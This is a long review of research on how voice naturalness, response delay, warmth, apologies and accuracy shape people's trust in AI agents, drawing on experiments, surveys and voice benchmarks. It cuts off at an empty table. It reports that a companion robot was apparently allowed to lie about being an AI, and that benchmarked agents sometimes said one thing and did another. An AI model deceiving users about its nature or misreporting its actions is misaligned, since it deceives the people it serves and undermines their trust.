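The survey probably overstates how much wrong answers reduce trust in practice, because it told participants that the assistant had made a mistake. In ordinary use, people have to discover a mistake themselves, and a mistake they never discover doesn't reduce their trust. In one of the real examples, an assistant told a user that a Taco Bell was open until 1 a.m., and the user found out that it had closed at 11:30 p.m. only after driving there.

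Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 12 users, who often stopped using the assistant for the task it had failed at but kept using it for easier ones, such as playing music. After a while they tried the failed task again. This matches the survey, in which people who had just read about a failure would trust the assistant moderately to play a song (3.29 out of 5) but hardly at all to transfer money (1.56). The interviewees used voice assistants regularly, so the interviews did not include people who had given up on them.

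### Warmth and the decision to check

People can catch errors by looking things up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress, but the chatbot named a species of mosquito. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

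Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and not on the answer itself. Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing. These habits don't improve calibration much, because they lead people either to waste effort checking right answers or to accept wrong ones.

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking does not imply distrust. A pharmacist may look up every unusual dose in a reference book even when she trusts her colleagues to know it. If checking depends on habit, a low rate of checking is not good evidence of high trust.

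In a study by Yazan and colleagues, about half the participants used a chatbot with a warm conversational style and the rest used a neutral one. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. They were paid for each question they answered, whether or not they got it right, so they had little reason to be careful. Because the warmth was in the chatbot's wording, the study can't show whether a warm voice would have the same effect.

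Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, measured what people did after an agent failed. In each of seven rounds, 132 students decided how many of 100 virtual coins to invest on a chatbot's advice. The chatbot wrote to them either as a friend or as a servant who called them "master", and a researcher in another room typed its messages. The experimenters made the investments lose money in the fourth and sixth rounds.

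Students invested more with the friend, as Mou and colleagues had predicted. Their investments also stayed steadier after the losses, although Mou and colleagues had expected a friend's failure to do more damage because it might feel like a betrayal. They describe friendship as a buffer against the loss of trust. But if the losses are a sign of bad advice, that buffer keeps people from learning from them. The comparison does not show whether the friendly style increased investment or the servile style reduced it.

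### Corrections and apologies

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a social chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, such as the claim that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew, an "expert" chatbot or a web page.

All three corrections reduced belief in the myth about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness 5.59 out of 7 when the correction came from Drew, 4.79 when it came from the expert and 4.76 when it came from the web page. One participant said Drew seemed more honest for being willing to check and correct its own statements.

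Drew received higher ratings when it corrected itself than when the correction came from outside. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. But participants rated Drew only at the end, and Drew made a mistake in every group, so the experiment doesn't show that its ratings stayed as high as before the error. The test statistics also imply that the comparison covered only 102 of the 120 participants.

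Drew's messages were typed, but earlier research on voice assistants suggests a similar effect. Baughan and colleagues describe an experiment by Cuadra and colleagues in which people thought much better of a voice assistant that corrected its own mistakes, but could think worse of it if it tried to correct a mistake it hadn't made. An agent that often corrects itself therefore needs to identify its mistakes accurately.

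Apologies seem to work better when the agent accepts responsibility. Mahmood and colleagues found that people considered a voice shopping assistant more intelligent and likeable when it accepted blame than when it shifted blame elsewhere. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites similar results for robots that fail through lack of competence.

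The best way to explain an error may also depend on how human the agent seems. According to *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Kim and Song found that human-like agents restored more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did better by blaming circumstances. If this applies to voices, an agent with a natural voice should say "I got that wrong", while one with a robotic voice might do better to blame a bad connection, though this would be poor practice if the connection was fine.

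Trust may be harder to recover after some failures than after a bad song choice. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* argues that people begin with fairly high trust, which can fall below its starting level after a violation. The agent then has to overcome negative feelings and show that it is competent. Sen and Lee cite research in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in a robot after repeated failures, but evidence that the system had improved raised trust above its original level.

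An apology that restores trust can leave the user worse off. If the woman's agent apologises for one wrong answer about medicines but is just as likely to give another, she would be safer if her trust stayed low. Explanations carry a similar risk because they can increase misplaced confidence, as *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* notes.

### Sounding unsure

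An agent could also warn people before they accept an error by sounding doubtful when it is likely to be wrong. In text, it can hedge with words such as "might" and "possibly". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier findings that such hedges lower trust and that confident wording raises it, even when the answer is wrong.

A voice can express doubt without any change of wording. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reports that speakers sound more confident when they talk faster and louder, pause less, and use a lower, falling pitch. The same cues work in synthetic speech. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes an experiment in which synthetic speech sounded least confident with a filler such as "um" in the middle of a sentence. These studies mostly measured how confident the speaker sounded, and they didn't test whether hearing doubt led listeners to reject more wrong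 answers.

Doubting an agent's answers helps users only if they doubt wrong answers more than right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less likely to accept answers but didn't make their decisions more accurate. This could happen in the earlier example if the agent hedged all 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and the user's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers each fell by 10 percentage points. She would then accept 3 fewer wrong answers, but also 7 fewer right ones.

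Even selective doubt may not help a person who has no better source of advice. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in the same paper, people relied less on an AI when it showed low confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also found those cases difficult. The woman with the cold would face this problem if the agent said it was unsure on a Sunday night and the pharmacy was closed.

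*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* tested a synthetic voice that read recognised text back to people and slowed down where the recogniser had low confidence. Listeners judged correctly whether there was an error 85 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when all of the speech was slowed. But a confidence score only estimates whether the words were recognised correctly. Slowing down could help the woman notice that the agent had misheard the name of her cold remedy, but not that its advice about whether she could take it was wrong.

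## Experiments that vary voice, delay or accuracy together

A caller experiences an agent's voice, delay and answer within a few seconds of each other, but most experiments change only one of the three. Jones and colleagues found a gap of 46 percentage points between how often people followed a reliable adviser and an unreliable one. Maslych and colleagues found that delay explained 6.5 percent of the variation in ratings of competence. Such experiments use different tasks, people and units, so we can't tell from their results which effect is larger.

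A single-factor study also holds every other factor at a fixed level, and its result may apply only at those levels. If every answer in a voice experiment is correct, the experiment can't show whether a natural voice makes people more forgiving of errors.

### What a factorial design adds

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors on the same task. An experiment with two voices and two levels of accuracy has four combinations and is called a 2×2 design. The table gives invented trust scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, for two possible outcomes of such an experiment.

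| Invented scores | No interaction: right answers | No interaction: wrong answers | Interaction: right answers | Interaction: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic voice | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Natural voice | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A main effect is the average change that one factor produces across all levels of the other. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. In both invented results, the main effect of the natural voice is one point. In the result without an interaction, the natural voice adds one point of trust whether the answers are right or wrong. In the result with an interaction, it adds two points when the answers are wrong and none when they are right, so it only reduces the trust the agent loses through its mistakes. A researcher who tested only right answers would then conclude that voice doesn't affect trust.

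Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. If each of the four groups has n people, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are

main effect: σ / √n

interaction: 2σ / √n

where the interaction is the voice effect for wrong answers minus the voice effect for right ones. It takes four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the same size in points.

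Small studies therefore tend to miss interactions. In van Ruijven's bachelor's thesis, *The effect of different voices in robots* (2025), 40 people talked to a small robot that had a human-like or mechanical voice and acted as a life coach or a sudoku helper. Each group had 9 to 11 people. Neither voice nor its interaction with the task had a significant effect on any of the nine scales, four of which measured trust. But with ten people in a group, an interaction has to be nearly 1.8 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of being detected, and few effects in this field are close to that large.

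### Voice against the quality of advice

Westby, Radke and colleagues compared voice and accuracy most directly, in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*. They put 69 people into 20 teams, which had 40 minutes on a video call to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An agent called the Puzzle Master, present only as a voice, gave every team six clues at fixed times. The clues were true for half the teams and false for the other half. For example, one curse depended on whether the gems in a chest touched. The helpful agent said the rule was about the separation between gems, and the unhelpful agent said it was about their sizes. The voice was either a recording of an actress or obviously robotic synthetic speech.

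Afterwards, each participant rated the agent. The table, calculated from Westby and colleagues' regression, shows how many points higher each of the other three versions scored than the version with a robotic voice and false clues. The trust scale spanned 24 points and the other scales spanned 20.

| Version of the agent | Trust | Perceived intelligence | Anthropomorphism | Animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
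| Human voice, false clues | +1.9 | +2.4 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| Robotic voice, true clues | +15.6 | +6.5 | +3.5 | +4.0 |
| Human voice, true clues | +14.3 | +4.9 | +1.2 | +0.9 |

On average, true clues raised trust by 14.0 points and the human voice raised it by 0.3. Neither the voice nor its interaction with the clues had a significant effect on trust or perceived intelligence.

The results for anthropomorphism were different. When the clues were false, people rated the human voice as more human-like than the robotic one, but when the clues were true, they rated the robotic voice as more human-like. These effects nearly cancel, leaving an average difference of about 0.1 points, so a researcher who looked only at the main effect would conclude that a real woman and a robotic synthesiser sounded equally human. Westby and colleagues suggest that people expected a human-sounding teammate to struggle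 with the puzzle as they did, and a robotic one to know the answers. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and voice and clues together accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in anthropomorphism.

The 14-point advantage of true clues is probably inflated. Only one of the six statements on the trust questionnaire was directly about trusting the clues. Others were about whether the agent "gave helpful clues", was competent and was useful, so the scale partly measured whether participants had noticed if the clues were true. The small voice effect is also uncertain. For false clues, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 7 points, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even 7 points is only half the advantage of true clues.

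Westby and colleagues also measured how many of the puzzle's seven milestones each team passed. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had passed 1.4 more milestones than teams with false ones, and voice made no detectable difference. By the end, the gap was 1.2 milestones and no longer significant. They think some teams worked out that the agent was unhelpful and caught up. This may be right, but the gap hardly shrank, and with only five teams in each group, the loss of significance is weak evidence for it.

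The finding that accuracy matters more than voice also depends on how much Westby and colleagues varied each one. They compared entirely true clues with entirely false ones, the largest possible difference in accuracy. If trust rises in a straight line with the share of true clues, each percentage point of accuracy would add 0.14 points of trust, and an improvement from 90 to 95 percent would add 0.7. The data don't rule out that a better voice would raise trust by more than that. A company choosing between two good agents is comparing accuracies much closer to 90 and 95 percent than to 0 and 100.

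Westby and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp that used a less extreme contrast between good and mixed advice. Players of a puzzle game asked for more advice from the agents that gave good advice, whatever those agents looked like. The players also trusted a virtual character and a human more than a plain computer, both in what they said and what they did. So human-likeness did increase trust when the difference in advice was smaller, although Kulms and Kopp varied the adviser's whole appearance, not only its voice.

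### A voice that sets expectations

Voice may affect trust most before people have any evidence about an agent, and may then affect how they interpret the evidence they get. Torre, Goslin and colleagues tested this in *Trust in artificial voices* (2018), using an investment game in three experiments. In each of 20 rounds, a player received some money and chose how much to hand to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner returned part of it. Generous partners always returned more than the player had invested, and mean partners always returned less. The researchers measured trust by the amount invested.

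In the first experiment, 44 British players heard a computer partner speak with either a standard southern accent, which earlier listeners had found trustworthy, or a Liverpool accent, which they had not. Players could invest up to £8. When the partner was generous, they invested an average of £6.34 with the southern voice and £5.30 with the Liverpool one. When the partner was stingy, they invested £2.14 with the southern voice and £3.06 with the Liverpool one. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 108 players and a Birmingham accent instead of the Liverpool one, but the differences were at most about half as large.

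Torre and colleagues call this a congruency effect. Players expected the southern speaker to be trustworthy, so they rewarded him when he was generous and punished him when he was mean. They expected less from the Liverpool speaker, so they reacted less harshly when he was mean. In the first experiment, players gave the two speakers almost identical sums on average, £4.24 and £4.18, but gave generous partners over £3 more than mean ones. Behaviour mattered far more than voice here too, but the accent changed how strongly people reacted to behaviour.

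The third experiment tested naturalness. A robot spoke to 120 players in either a woman's recorded voice or the same recording with its pitch flattened and a filter added to make it sound robotic. This isolates naturalness better than comparing two unrelated voices, because the speaker and the words stay the same. When the robot was generous, players tended to invest more with the robotic voice, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). When the robot was mean, voice made no overall difference. Players invested more with the natural voice only in the second half of the game, after they had been losing for ten rounds.

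Torre and colleagues also explain this result by congruency, but that explanation fits the accent results better. Here it requires the robotic voice to have made the better first impression, since that voice did better when the agent was generous and worse when it was mean. However, Kühne and colleagues, among others, found that listeners considered human voices more trustworthy than robotic ones. A simpler explanation is that people keep giving a natural voice another chance. Either way, a mean partner is unfair rather than mistaken, so the game measures whether people think an agent is on their side more than whether they think it is right.

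### Natural voices that give bad advice

*Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance* (Becker, Braach and colleagues, 2025) tested how a robot's voice affects people's responses to its wrong advice. First, 60 people helped choose a natural voice and a mechanical one. Then 68 people played Battleship, in which players guess where ships lie on a hidden grid, with a robot assistant that suggested moves and was repeatedly wrong. Players were more likely to rely on the robot with the natural voice despite its bad advice, and they perceived it as safer. Becker and colleagues detected no direct effect of voice on trust, and they conclude that natural voices might not lead to overreliance.

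That conclusion is hard to square with the result. People can accept more wrong answers, and so overrely, without reporting more trust.

The conclusion could still be right if the extra reliance was on good suggestions. Suppose a robot makes ten good suggestions and ten bad ones, and a natural voice leads players to accept two more. The voice has improved their game if both are good, but has made them overrely if both are bad. Only separate acceptance rates for good and bad advice could show which happened, though an overall tendency to rely on the robot "despite repeated incorrect advice" suggests overreliance.

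Becker and colleagues are also unclear about what their measures represent. They describe acceptance of the robot's advice as an indicator of trust and response time as an indicator of compliance. Taken literally, this would mean that the voice changed how quickly people responded but not whether they took the advice. That contradicts the statement that people were more likely to rely on the natural voice, so the effect on reliance is less certain than it first appears.

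The lack of an effect on trust is weak evidence too. If half the players heard each voice, the difference in trust had to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is larger than the average effect of a robot's attributes in Hancock and colleagues' pooled experiments.

Players may have followed more of the natural voice's suggestions because it was easier to understand, not because it sounded natural. According to van Ruijven, the natural voice was also low-pitched, while the mechanical one had a neutral pitch. The reason hardly matters for safety, since wrong advice does the same harm whether people accept it because the voice is clear or because it is charming.

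Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports the opposite tendency. People like personable AI more but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. A personable manner isn't the same as a natural voice, so the two findings may not conflict. Still, they make it risky to assume that making an agent more likeable also makes people follow its suggestions.

What participants said and what they did differed more clearly in another study of a robot that gave bad directions. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (Romeo, Torre and colleagues, 2025), the humanoid robot Pepper searched a fabric maze for a basket of treasure while participants sat in the next room. At each of nine junctions, Pepper listed the possible directions and recommended one, and the participant decided where it should go. Participants earned a second shopping voucher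 if Pepper found the treasure and got back before its battery supposedly ran out, so wrong turns could lose them the voucher.

The robot Pepper made mistakes at set points, then tried to repair trust by justifying the mistake, promising to do better or denying responsibility. It spoke in either its default voice or a more advanced synthetic one. People trusted the robot more during the game when it used the advanced voice, but in the questionnaires they reported trusting it more with the default voice. This fits Torre's claim in *The impact of voice on trust attributions* that what people say about a speaker's trustworthiness doesn't predict whether they will act on it.

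All three repair strategies worked, including denial. In the wording that Romeo and colleagues pretested, Pepper denied responsibility by insisting that its sensor readings had been correct. Every version of Pepper made mistakes, so the experiment can't compare the effects of voice and repair strategy with the effect of reliability.

### Expressive robots that break social rules

Becker and colleagues' result and the later rounds of the investment game suggest that failures reduce trust less when an agent is human-like. Westby and colleagues cite a 2016 study by de Visser and colleagues in which trust in human-like agents fell less after a mistake. Ten years later, an experiment that de Visser worked on suggested the opposite.

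In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) crossed a robot's performance with its expressiveness and measured people's brain activity, oxytocin levels, reported trust and decisions. Errors reliably reduced trust and the robot's influence. Errors by the expressive robot also produced more activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in reasoning about other people. Higher oxytocin levels went with lower trust, most strongly when the expressive robot made errors, although the hormone has a reputation for promoting bonding. Topoglu and colleagues interpret this as vigilance towards a partner who has broken a social rule.

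Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports an experiment in which fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a robot that a hidden person operated from a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men and stayed still with the rest. The men chatted with it, chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised the ranking, and the researchers counted how often the men changed their minds to match it. Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two sessions. In the last, it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted, and asked the men to repeat themselves, and its influence over their decisions fell by more than half.

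The two universities involved describe the effect of expressiveness differently. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel reports that trust fell sharply with both robots, but that the loss of trust affected people's decisions only with the expressive one. Topoglu and colleagues' own summary supports an amplifying effect mainly with brain and hormone data, so the effect is better established for people's physiological responses than for how much trust they lost.

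The errors always came last, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the overall drop. Topoglu and colleagues checked this with analyses in which the order varied, and describe the support as small but in the same direction. Order can't explain differences between the expressive and motionless robots, because both groups had the sessions in the same order.

The experiment's implications for voices are less clear. Expressiveness here meant gestures, gaze and nods, and both robots spoke the same lines. The men also experienced interruptions, which are faults of timing, in the same session as illogical arguments, which are faults of reasoning, although a phone agent could make either error without the other. The tasks did not have right answers in the way that a question about two medicines does. Changing a ranking of paintings to please a robot shows the robot's influence, but does no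 harm if the robot is wrong.

The type of failure may explain why human-likeness helps in some studies and hurts in others. People may judge a human-like machine as they would a person, seeing a wrong grid reference as an honest mistake but repeated interruptions as rude. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of failure with natural and robotic voices.

Restaurant experiments show that a robot's voice and body can have different effects. *It's not just what is said, but how it is said* (Rutsatz, 2026) describes five studies from the University of Augsburg in which a service robot brought the wrong order. Customers felt more supported when the robot had a human-like voice, mainly if it offered no discount. A more human-like appearance had no comparable benefit. The studies measured support and satisfaction rather than trust, but the result is a reason not to assume that a warm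 voice makes errors more damaging just because a nodding head does.

### Three assistants that differed in five ways

None of these experiments set out to vary response delay, but *Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied it along with nearly everything else. In that study, 49 people talked to three voice assistants while planning a trip, making up a story or having their fortunes told. All three assistants used the same synthetic voice and language model, but they differed in the settings shown in the table.

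| Setting | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | None | 4.5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Sound | Clear | Background noise | Background noise and dropouts |
| Personality | Warm, competent | Flat, emotionless | Irritated, inconsistent |
| Maximum answer length (word fragments) | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Error handling | Acknowledged and repaired errors | No repair | Silent or unhelpful |
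| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.79 | 3.11 | 2.76 |

Forty of the 49 participants ranked assistant A first. It would be easy to cite this as evidence that delay destroys trust, since trust falls as delay rises. But the drop of 1.68 points from A to B is the sum of five effects and any interactions among them:

1.68 = delay + noise + personality + length + error handling + interactions

Ma and colleagues changed all five properties between assistants A and B, so that comparison can't show how much each property contributed to the drop. Background noise could account for all of it or none of it. Comparing B with C doesn't help, because all five properties change again. With three levels of each property, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible assistants, and the study tested three of them.

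Participants' comments don't separate the causes either. One praised A both for understanding their voice and for having no background noise. Another complained that B sent every message twice, which wasn't one of the planned differences. The noise also tested the effect of sound clarity, not voice naturalness, because the voice itself was identical.

Changing several factors at once suited Ma and colleagues' purpose. They wanted to know whether a computer could detect from people's speech if they were having a good or bad experience, so they needed some experiences to be reliably bad. But their trust ratings can't show the effect of delay alone.

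Lavnikevich's voice experiment is better for comparing the effects of delay and accuracy, because participants heard both right and wrong answers after both short and long waits. Accuracy changed how often they believed an answer by 12.7 percentage points, while delay changed it by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy seems to have mattered more than delay even though nobody told participants which answers were wrong. Adding a robotic voice to this design would create eight combinations of voice, delay and accuracy. Each person could hear all eight over many questions, and a small payment for each correct judgement would give them a financial stake in judging correctly.

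## Surveys, interviews and studies of agents in use

People who use an agent in daily life can miss a flight or leave a bill unpaid because of a wrong answer, which hardly ever happens in a laboratory. They also use the same agent for months, and they can explain why they trust it or stopped trusting it. But researchers don't control what else differs between these users. If frequent users trust an agent more, their trust may be a result of using it or the reason they use it so often.

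Surveys and interviews also miss errors that users never noticed. A user who believed a wrong answer would tell a researcher that the agent had helped.

### What people say about false answers

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online about their experience of hallucinations, with ChatGPT as the example. The questions were not about voice. They recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and 94 percent of respondents lived in Germany or Switzerland. Of the 187 respondents who had used a language model, 49 percent said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small loss of trust and 31 percent a large one.

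The 49 percent of respondents who reported unchanged trust may include many who had never knowingly met a hallucination. Only 68 percent were sure they had met one, while 18 percent said they hadn't and 14 percent didn't know. If everyone in the last two groups reported unchanged trust, they make up 32 of the 49 percentage points. The remaining 17 points would then be only a quarter of the 68 percent who had knowingly met a hallucination.

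The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a few of the people who reported losing trust seem to have lost it while filling in the survey. The survey showed them an example of a hallucination, and one respondent wrote that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted ChatGPT 100 percent when a mistake wouldn't matter and 70 to 80 percent when it would. Only 11 percent described adjusting their trust like this, and 25 percent said they checked answers according to what was at stake. These figures come from free-text comments, so others may do the same without mentioning it. The survey didn't measure how often ChatGPT was right, so it can't establish whether people who were more careful with important questions trusted it the right amount.

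People's reports of how often they check AI output are also doubtful. In this survey, 38 percent said they always checked, 51 percent sometimes and 11 percent never. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents also contradicted themselves, claiming to check everything and then admitting that they accepted summaries uncritically.

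In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud while using Microsoft's Copilot, a typed assistant, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but the students didn't feel they needed to check the citations. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used.

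Older people who use voice assistants also say they want reasons. Georgia Tech's *New Study Shows Explainability is a Must for Older Adults* reports, from interviews with 23 older adults who live alone and use Alexa or Google Home, that they are unlikely to trust AI that doesn't explain itself. The Copilot study is a reason to be careful with this finding, because an explanation can raise trust even when nobody examines it.

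The students often blamed their own prompts when Copilot's answers disappointed them. Someone who blames herself for a bad answer has no reason to trust the agent less.

### Robots in homes and a hospital

Pinto-Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Social Robots with LLMs for Engaging Human Interaction*, built a companion for lonely older people by connecting the robot Pepper to ChatGPT 3.5. The software summarised each conversation and used the summary in the next one, so that Pepper could ask about things the person had mentioned, such as a cat. The researchers first tested it with 43 people aged 25 to 35 at Ghent University. Seven people aged 73 to 88 then had two conversations each with it, mostly in their own homes.

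With the young adults, Pepper took an average of 9 seconds to answer, and the interruption rate was 40 percent. About 70 percent of this group complained about delays and disruptions. For the older adults, the researchers adjusted the length of silence Pepper waited for before replying, typically to about 1.8 seconds. The interruption rate was 13 percent, although answers still took about 7 seconds. The older adults mostly tolerated this delay, although it was longer than those that lowered ratings in the virtual-reality experiment. One called the slower pace understandable in a robot.

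Pinto-Bernal and colleagues conclude that memory, better turn-taking and voices with a familiar accent improved trust. Users said they liked these features. About a third of the young adults mentioned the memory, and several took it as a sign of attentiveness. But nobody talked to a version without a memory, so the study can't show that memory raised trust. The young adults' ratings of trust also varied more than their ratings of naturalness and enjoyment. The older adults were acquaintances of acquaintances and new to robots, and a researcher was in the room with them, all of which may have made their feedback more positive.

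The trust the older adults described was mostly affective. One said that a person who felt sad could confide in Pepper. Some of this trust may have rested on deception, because Pepper's instructions "permitted" it to lie rather than reveal that it was an AI language model. Pinto-Bernal and colleagues counted "I am an AI" and "I do not have feelings" among its hallucinations because such remarks broke the character, although the first was true. Pepper's statements were rarely vague or contradictory, and participants generally tolerated those that were.

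Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, tested a robot in a Paris hospital before and after giving it a language model. Patients at a geriatric day clinic could ask it for directions, appointment times or entertainment. Ten patients used the older version in mid-2023, and 18 others used the new one that autumn. The table shows the percentage of exchanges with each outcome. One exchange could contain several errors.

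| Outcome | Before (36 exchanges) | After (94 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 25.0 | 74.5 |
| No error of any kind | 27.8 | 70.2 |
| Robot failed to understand | 47.2 | 17.0 |
| Unrelated, incoherent or unsuitable reply | 36.1 | 14.9 |
| Reply cut off before the end | 0 | 14.9 |
| Technical fault | 11.1 | 11.7 |

Patients' ratings of the robot's acceptability rose from 12.8 to 20.8 out of 30. Only one of the six items on that scale concerns trust, so the rise is weak evidence of greater trust. The language model may not have caused all of the gains, because the researchers also improved the on-screen transcript and the vision software, and different patients took part. But success tripled, and differences between the patients alone are unlikely to explain so large a change.

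A more important limitation here is that none of the error categories covers a fluent, relevant answer that is false. If the new version confidently sent a patient down the wrong corridor, the exchange might have counted as a success. Language models are prone to this kind of error, so the real improvement could be smaller than it appears in the table.

Like the students with Copilot, some patients blamed themselves when the robot failed. They asked whether they were speaking loudly enough, or whether the face mask was the problem. Patients who talked more actively tended to find the robot less acceptable (r = −0.27). Blavette and colleagues suggest that some were talking more to repair misunderstandings. A company could therefore mistake long, lively calls for a sign of trust when they indicate less of it.

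### How often spoken agents fail

Surveys seldom measure how often an agent is right, but benchmarks with simulated callers do. *EVA-Bench*, which Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow published in 2026, tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight, with five attempts per system at each scenario. To pass on accuracy, a system had to leave the customer's records exactly right, keep to the facts and the company's policy, and pronounce details such as confirmation codes correctly. A separate score for the caller's experience covered timing, brevity and whether the conversation made progress.

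The table shows four of the systems, with figures in percent. Where three names appear, they are the recogniser, language model and synthesiser of a cascade. GPT-Realtime-1.5 is a single speech model.

| System | Accurate, average attempt | Accurate at least once in five | Accurate all five times | Good experience, average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4, Sonic 3 | 50 | 81 | 22 | 1 |
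| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash, Conversational v3 | 49 | 73 | 27 | 2 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 47 | 71 | 28 | 57 |
| Cohere, Gemma 4 26B, Voxtral | 21 | 42 | 6 | 21 |

The best system got half its calls fully right. None of the 12 systems scored above 50 percent on both accuracy and experience. The most accurate cascades scored poorly on experience mainly because they were slow, taking more than five seconds on average when they had to look something up.

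The figure for all five attempts comes from

R = (p₁⁵ + p₂⁵ + … + p_N⁵) / N

where p is the share of attempts at one scenario that the system passed, and N is the number of scenarios. Two agents with the same average can have very different values of R. Suppose one always succeeds on half the scenarios and always fails on the other half. Its R is 50 percent, and callers can learn what to use it for. Suppose another has an even chance on every scenario. Its R is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, and callers can learn nothing except that it is a coin toss. The first system in the table falls between these two cases. Across all 12, the median gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 44 percentage points.

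This makes it harder for real users to judge how much to trust an agent. A caller whose agent rebooked one flight perfectly has some reason to trust it with the next one, but probably less than she thinks. Lee and See's review found that unpredictable faults reduce trust more than constant ones, if the user notices them.

GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the records correct in 74 percent of attempts but passed all the accuracy checks in only 47 percent. In the 27 percent that make up the difference, the records ended up correct even though the agent had said or done something wrong, such as misstating a fee. A user may well not notice such errors.

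In tests with simulated callers, a French accent and coffee-shop noise reduced task completion more for cascades than for single speech models. Each lowered the cascades' completion rate by about 10 percentage points on average, and together they lowered it by 19. The three single speech models lost at most 5 points on average, even with both, although noise made their timing worse. The test used only one accent and one noise, and the accented caller had a different voice, so the results don't show that single models handle accents well in general.

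*EVA-Bench* tested models released before GPT-Live. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) includes newer models among the 14 systems it tested on 100 simulated calls to an electricity company. Grok Voice completed 45 percent of the calls, Gemini 3.8 Live 40 percent, GPT-Live-1 39 percent and the weakest system 17 percent. GPT-Live-1 scores higher, at 74.5 percent, on the leaderboard for the second version of *τ-Voice*. The gap is partly deliberate, because Meyer and colleagues selected difficult calls with two to four requests each. They work for Veris AI, a company that runs such simulations. An agent's failure rate varies with the test, so callers have no single rate to match their trust to.

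A television in the background reduced completion more than any other noise. Across all systems, completion was 39 percent in quiet conditions, 41 percent with street noise and 9 percent with a television on. Some agents answered the broadcast as if the caller had spoken.

The most important result for trust is that the simulated caller, itself a voice model, reported being satisfied in 2,072 calls, 54 percent of which had failed. It would be told something like "your payment is recorded" but couldn't check whether the agent had recorded the right amount. People might be more suspicious, and they would eventually see their next bill, but at the end of the call they would have no more information than the simulated caller had. Even if real callers are only half as easily satisfied, a survey taken right after the call would greatly overstate how well the agent had done.

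An earlier version of the test, *VAmoS Bench* (2026), found at least 27 clear cases of an agent saying one thing and doing another, involving 10 of 11 agents. Agents also struggle to take down exact names and codes. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), they succeeded on 37 to 54 percent of tasks, even though the simulated caller spelled everything accurately and corrected them when they read a detail back wrongly. Agents repaired only 24 to 37 percent of the errors that their checks exposed. Reading back the name of the cold remedy would therefore be of limited help to the woman.

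### Complaints and benchmark scores

*Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,001 American adults that the customer-service AI company Parloa published in June 2026. Respondents most often chose a bot that "doesn't understand me" as their worst customer-service experience, at 26 percent, ahead of long hold times at 23 percent. Only 13.6 percent said they trusted AI with complex requests. That figure is a share of people, so comparing it with a completion rate of 40 percent can't show that the public is too distrustful. Parloa also has an interest in the finding that most bots are bad, because it sells bots that it presents as better.

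The table sets what users complain about beside what the benchmarks record.

| What users report | What benchmarks record |
|---|---|
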